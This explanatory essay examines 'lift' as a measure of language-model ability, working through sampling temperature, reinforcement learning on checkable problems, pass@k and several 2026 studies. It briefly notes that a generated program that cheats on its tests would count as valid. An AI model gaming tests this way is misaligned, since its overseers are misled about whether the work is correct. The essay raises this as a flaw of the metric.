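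Suppose an analyst gives a small model and a large one the same programming task. She draws 100,000 programs from the small model and runs the tests on them. She then sets a cut-off on a program's probability under the small model so that 100 of the 100,000 programs pass the tests and fall below the cut-off, which makes δ 0.001. She draws 1,000 programs from the large model, and 150 pass the tests and fall below the same cut-off. P is 0.15, so the large model's lift is 149.

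In another version of the method, the checker gives each output a validity between 0 and 1, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

This method uses only measured numbers, unlike the GPT-5 estimate. It still depends on the choice of small model, and a program that cheats on the tests would count as valid. Very rare targets also require many samples from the small model, about a billion to see a one-in-a-billion output once. The analyst could instead collect valid outputs from the large model and calculate how likely the small model was to write them. But this would miss valid outputs that the large model never writes, so it could make δ too low and the lift too high.

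### The temperature prediction

Users can often set a language model's *sampling temperature*, T. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely words more often. The software raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Chattopadhyay predicts that lift will be highest at an intermediate temperature. At low temperatures the text is valid but generic, and at high temperatures it is rare but often invalid.

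A toy model shows how this could happen. At a temperature of 1, it gives a stock answer with probability 0.6, each of three fresh answers with probability 0.1, and each of 1,000 nonsense answers with probability 0.0001. For simplicity, the temperature applies to whole answers instead of words. The target is the three fresh answers, which the baseline produces one time in 1,000.

| Temperature | Stock answer | Fresh answers | Nonsense | Lift |
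|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 76 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 299 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 18% | 61% | 183 |
| 2 | 7% | 8% | 85% | 80 |

The entropy of the answers rises all the way down the table, while the lift rises and then falls. Measuring both would therefore show that lift is not the same as randomness.

Chattopadhyay reports no test of the prediction, and nobody else seems to have published one. The closest evidence comes from research on mathematical problems by Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). They found that a *base model*, which had learned only to predict text, did worse at temperatures above 1 because its output became more random and less coherent. This supports the predicted fall at high temperatures, but they measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were rare, so they didn't test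 lift.

The lift may not peak at an intermediate temperature. If the model's most probable answer is already the rare valid one, as it might be for a difficult sum, the lift will be highest at the lowest temperature. Most people who have experimented with the setting would already expect the best writing to come from intermediate temperatures, so confirming the prediction would be only weak evidence for this definition of intelligence.

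### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a better real example. A model attempts many problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes the kinds of response that led to correct answers more likely. The model before training is an obvious baseline, the checker defines validity, and the trained model provides the induced distribution.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. The lift is (0.60 − 0.01)/0.01, or 59. But the untrained model could already solve the problem occasionally. Given 256 independent tries, it would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. It would need 92 tries to match the trained model's 60 per cent chance on a single try. Perhaps training reduced the number of tries needed without teaching the model anything new.

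Researchers study this question with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* tries is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they draw *n* answers, count the number of correct ones, *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Researchers then average the results over all the problems.

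Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models were better when they had only one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, a base model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 2,000 competition problems. These are the results for 821 similar problems that it had not trained on:

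| Training steps | Solved in one try | Lift | Solved within 256 tries | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 0 | 69.1% | 0 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 1.46 | 68.3% | −0.01 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 1.66 | 66.6% | −0.04 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 1.77 | 63.9% | −0.08 |

The lifts are not in the paper, but they can be calculated from its percentages. Training has a positive lift that keeps growing if a trajectory is one try, but a negative lift that keeps falling if a trajectory is a session of 256 tries. The definition allows either description of a trajectory, so even the sign of the score depends on how the analyst describes the task.

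Both results can be true. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Training then raises the average chance of solving a problem in one try from 10 to 45 per cent, but lowers the average chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries from almost 100 to 50 per cent.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains how training could cause such losses. If the base model rarely solves a problem, it may produce only wrong answers early in training and settle on one of its usual approaches before it finds a correct one. With a success rate of 1 per cent and eight tries at a time, as in the experiment above, all eight fail 92 per cent of the time. Consistent with this, Yue and colleagues found that using 32 tries instead of eight improved pass@k a little, although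 the base model still scored higher in the end.

### Lucky guesses and borrowed methods

With enough tries, a model may get the right answer by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Guessing may inflate scores when a model gets many tries, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

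The trained models also solved few problems that the base models did not. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

By contrast, a model trained by *distillation*, in which it learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did better than its base model however many tries they had. This suggests that pass@k with a large k can show when a model has acquired new methods, and that the reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly didn't supply any.

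### Evidence on the other side

Later studies disagree about how general this result is. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same crossover and concluded that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model without expanding what it can do, but it used only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes both sides of the debate, including an earlier study, ProRL, which argues that longer training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model didn't solve even with extensive sampling.

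Total scores can also hide gains, so a falling total doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable within 256 tries for the first time, while others stopped being solvable. As training went on, the losses increasingly offset the gains. Updating the model only on problems where all eight of its tries had failed raised its pass@256 above the base model's.

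The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model partway through learning to predict text improved its results with both one try and 32 tries. When the model was first trained to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at what it could already do.

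*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies models that search for information. Some of its questions take two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Within 64 tries, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. On mathematics, which the training did not include, both solved 84.

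They conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but the evidence for this is thin. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If neither model were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22 per cent of the time. Their comparison with a model trained to imitate worked solutions to the same training questions is more convincing. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and missed one that it solved.

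The most striking gains come from an image-generating model. Before training, it positioned two objects as the prompt asked, such as one to the left of the other, in 16 per cent of its pictures. After training, it did so in 94 per cent, a lift of 4.9. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports that the base model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 of these prompts, and that the trained model succeeded on them 93 per cent of the time.

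Failing 32 times doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed, since a model with a 2 per cent chance of success would fail all 32 times about half the time. But the trained model did as well on those 31 prompts as on the ones the base model had sometimes solved, whereas for other skills, the prompts that were hard before training tended to stay harder afterwards. So the model seems to have learned something general about positions, instead of just repeating its lucky successes.

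### Knowing the steps but not the sequence

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, training can make it do so more reliably. If it can carry out each step but not combine them, training may teach it to combine them, provided it occasionally gets a whole solution right. If it can't carry out the steps, it probably needs to learn them some other way first.

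Qu tested this on small language models with two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order turns 41873 into 18734 and then 48734. The models first learned each operation separately, and some also saw 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning. The table shows results on 150 new problems.

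| Model | Mixed examples | One try, before | 64 tries, before | One try, after | 64 tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 18.0% | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Without mixed examples, Qwen3 could carry out both operations perfectly but never combined them correctly, so reinforcement learning had no success to reward and the model learned nothing. With 100 mixed examples, it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then improved its results even when it had 64 tries.

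Gemma apparently learned to combine the operations from rare successes. Qu checked the training records and found that, before reinforcement learning, the model could solve six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries.

Lift ranks these results oddly. For one try, it is 6.1 for Qwen3 with 100 examples and 0.3 with 300. Gemma improved the most, but its lift is undefined because its measured baseline is 0. If Gemma's true success rate beforehand was 1 in 3,000, its lift was about 1,400. If the rate was 1 in a million, the lift was about 476,000. Lift is therefore most uncertain when a model appears to have gained a new ability.

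Averaging over problems makes this worse. Suppose training raises the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent on one problem and from 0.1 to 10 per cent on another. The lifts are 0.8 and 99. Their average is about 50, nearly all of it from the problem that the model still usually fails. Chattopadhyay averages the lifts over prompts in this way. Averaging the success rates before calculating the lift would give about 1.

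### Is the lift new ability?

A model whose success rate per try rises from 1 to 60 per cent has clearly become more useful if nobody can check its answers. The untrained model's 256 tries would typically include two or three correct answers, but the user wouldn't know which. With a reliable checker, the untrained model could do nearly as well by trying repeatedly, so the training mainly saves computation.

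I think it's reasonable to call reliability an ability, as we do with people. Someone who hits the bullseye once in 100 throws isn't a good darts player. But the lift of 59 doesn't show that the model has learned a method it lacked. Finding that out takes other evidence, such as how the model does over many tries or on new kinds of problem.

A language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to any text, so whether the base model could ever solve a problem is a poor test of whether an ability is new. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of tries. A more practical test is roughly how many tries the base model would need, which is about 1/δ. An ability with a baseline of 1 in 100 was already within easy reach, but at one in a trillion it was absent for practical purposes.

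A model can cross that distance by improving only at things it already does. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how reinforcement learning brings harder problems within reach, because the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time, and training raises this to 95 per cent:

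| Steps in the solution | Success before | Success after | Lift | Before, within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 0.36 | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 36% | 448 | 18% |
| 40 | 0.00006% | 13% | about 200,000 | 0.02% |

The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now sometimes solve 40-step problems that it would almost never have solved in 256 tries. Whether this is a new ability depends on whether "ability" means taking a step or solving the whole problem. Lift measures the change in whichever one the analyst chooses.

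Realised lift can't show whether training mostly brings out what was already in a model, but looking inside the model might help. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning, and concluded that reinforcement learning improves their behaviour by changing the final distribution of outputs, not by reshaping those representations. This supports the view that training mostly brings out what was already there, at least for arithmetic.

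Using the base model as the baseline also measures only what the training added. To score the whole model, an analyst needs a cruder baseline, such as random typing. If random typing has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing a correct solution, the model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time scores 1.996 on Chattopadhyay's double-logarithmic scale, and the one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 2.003.
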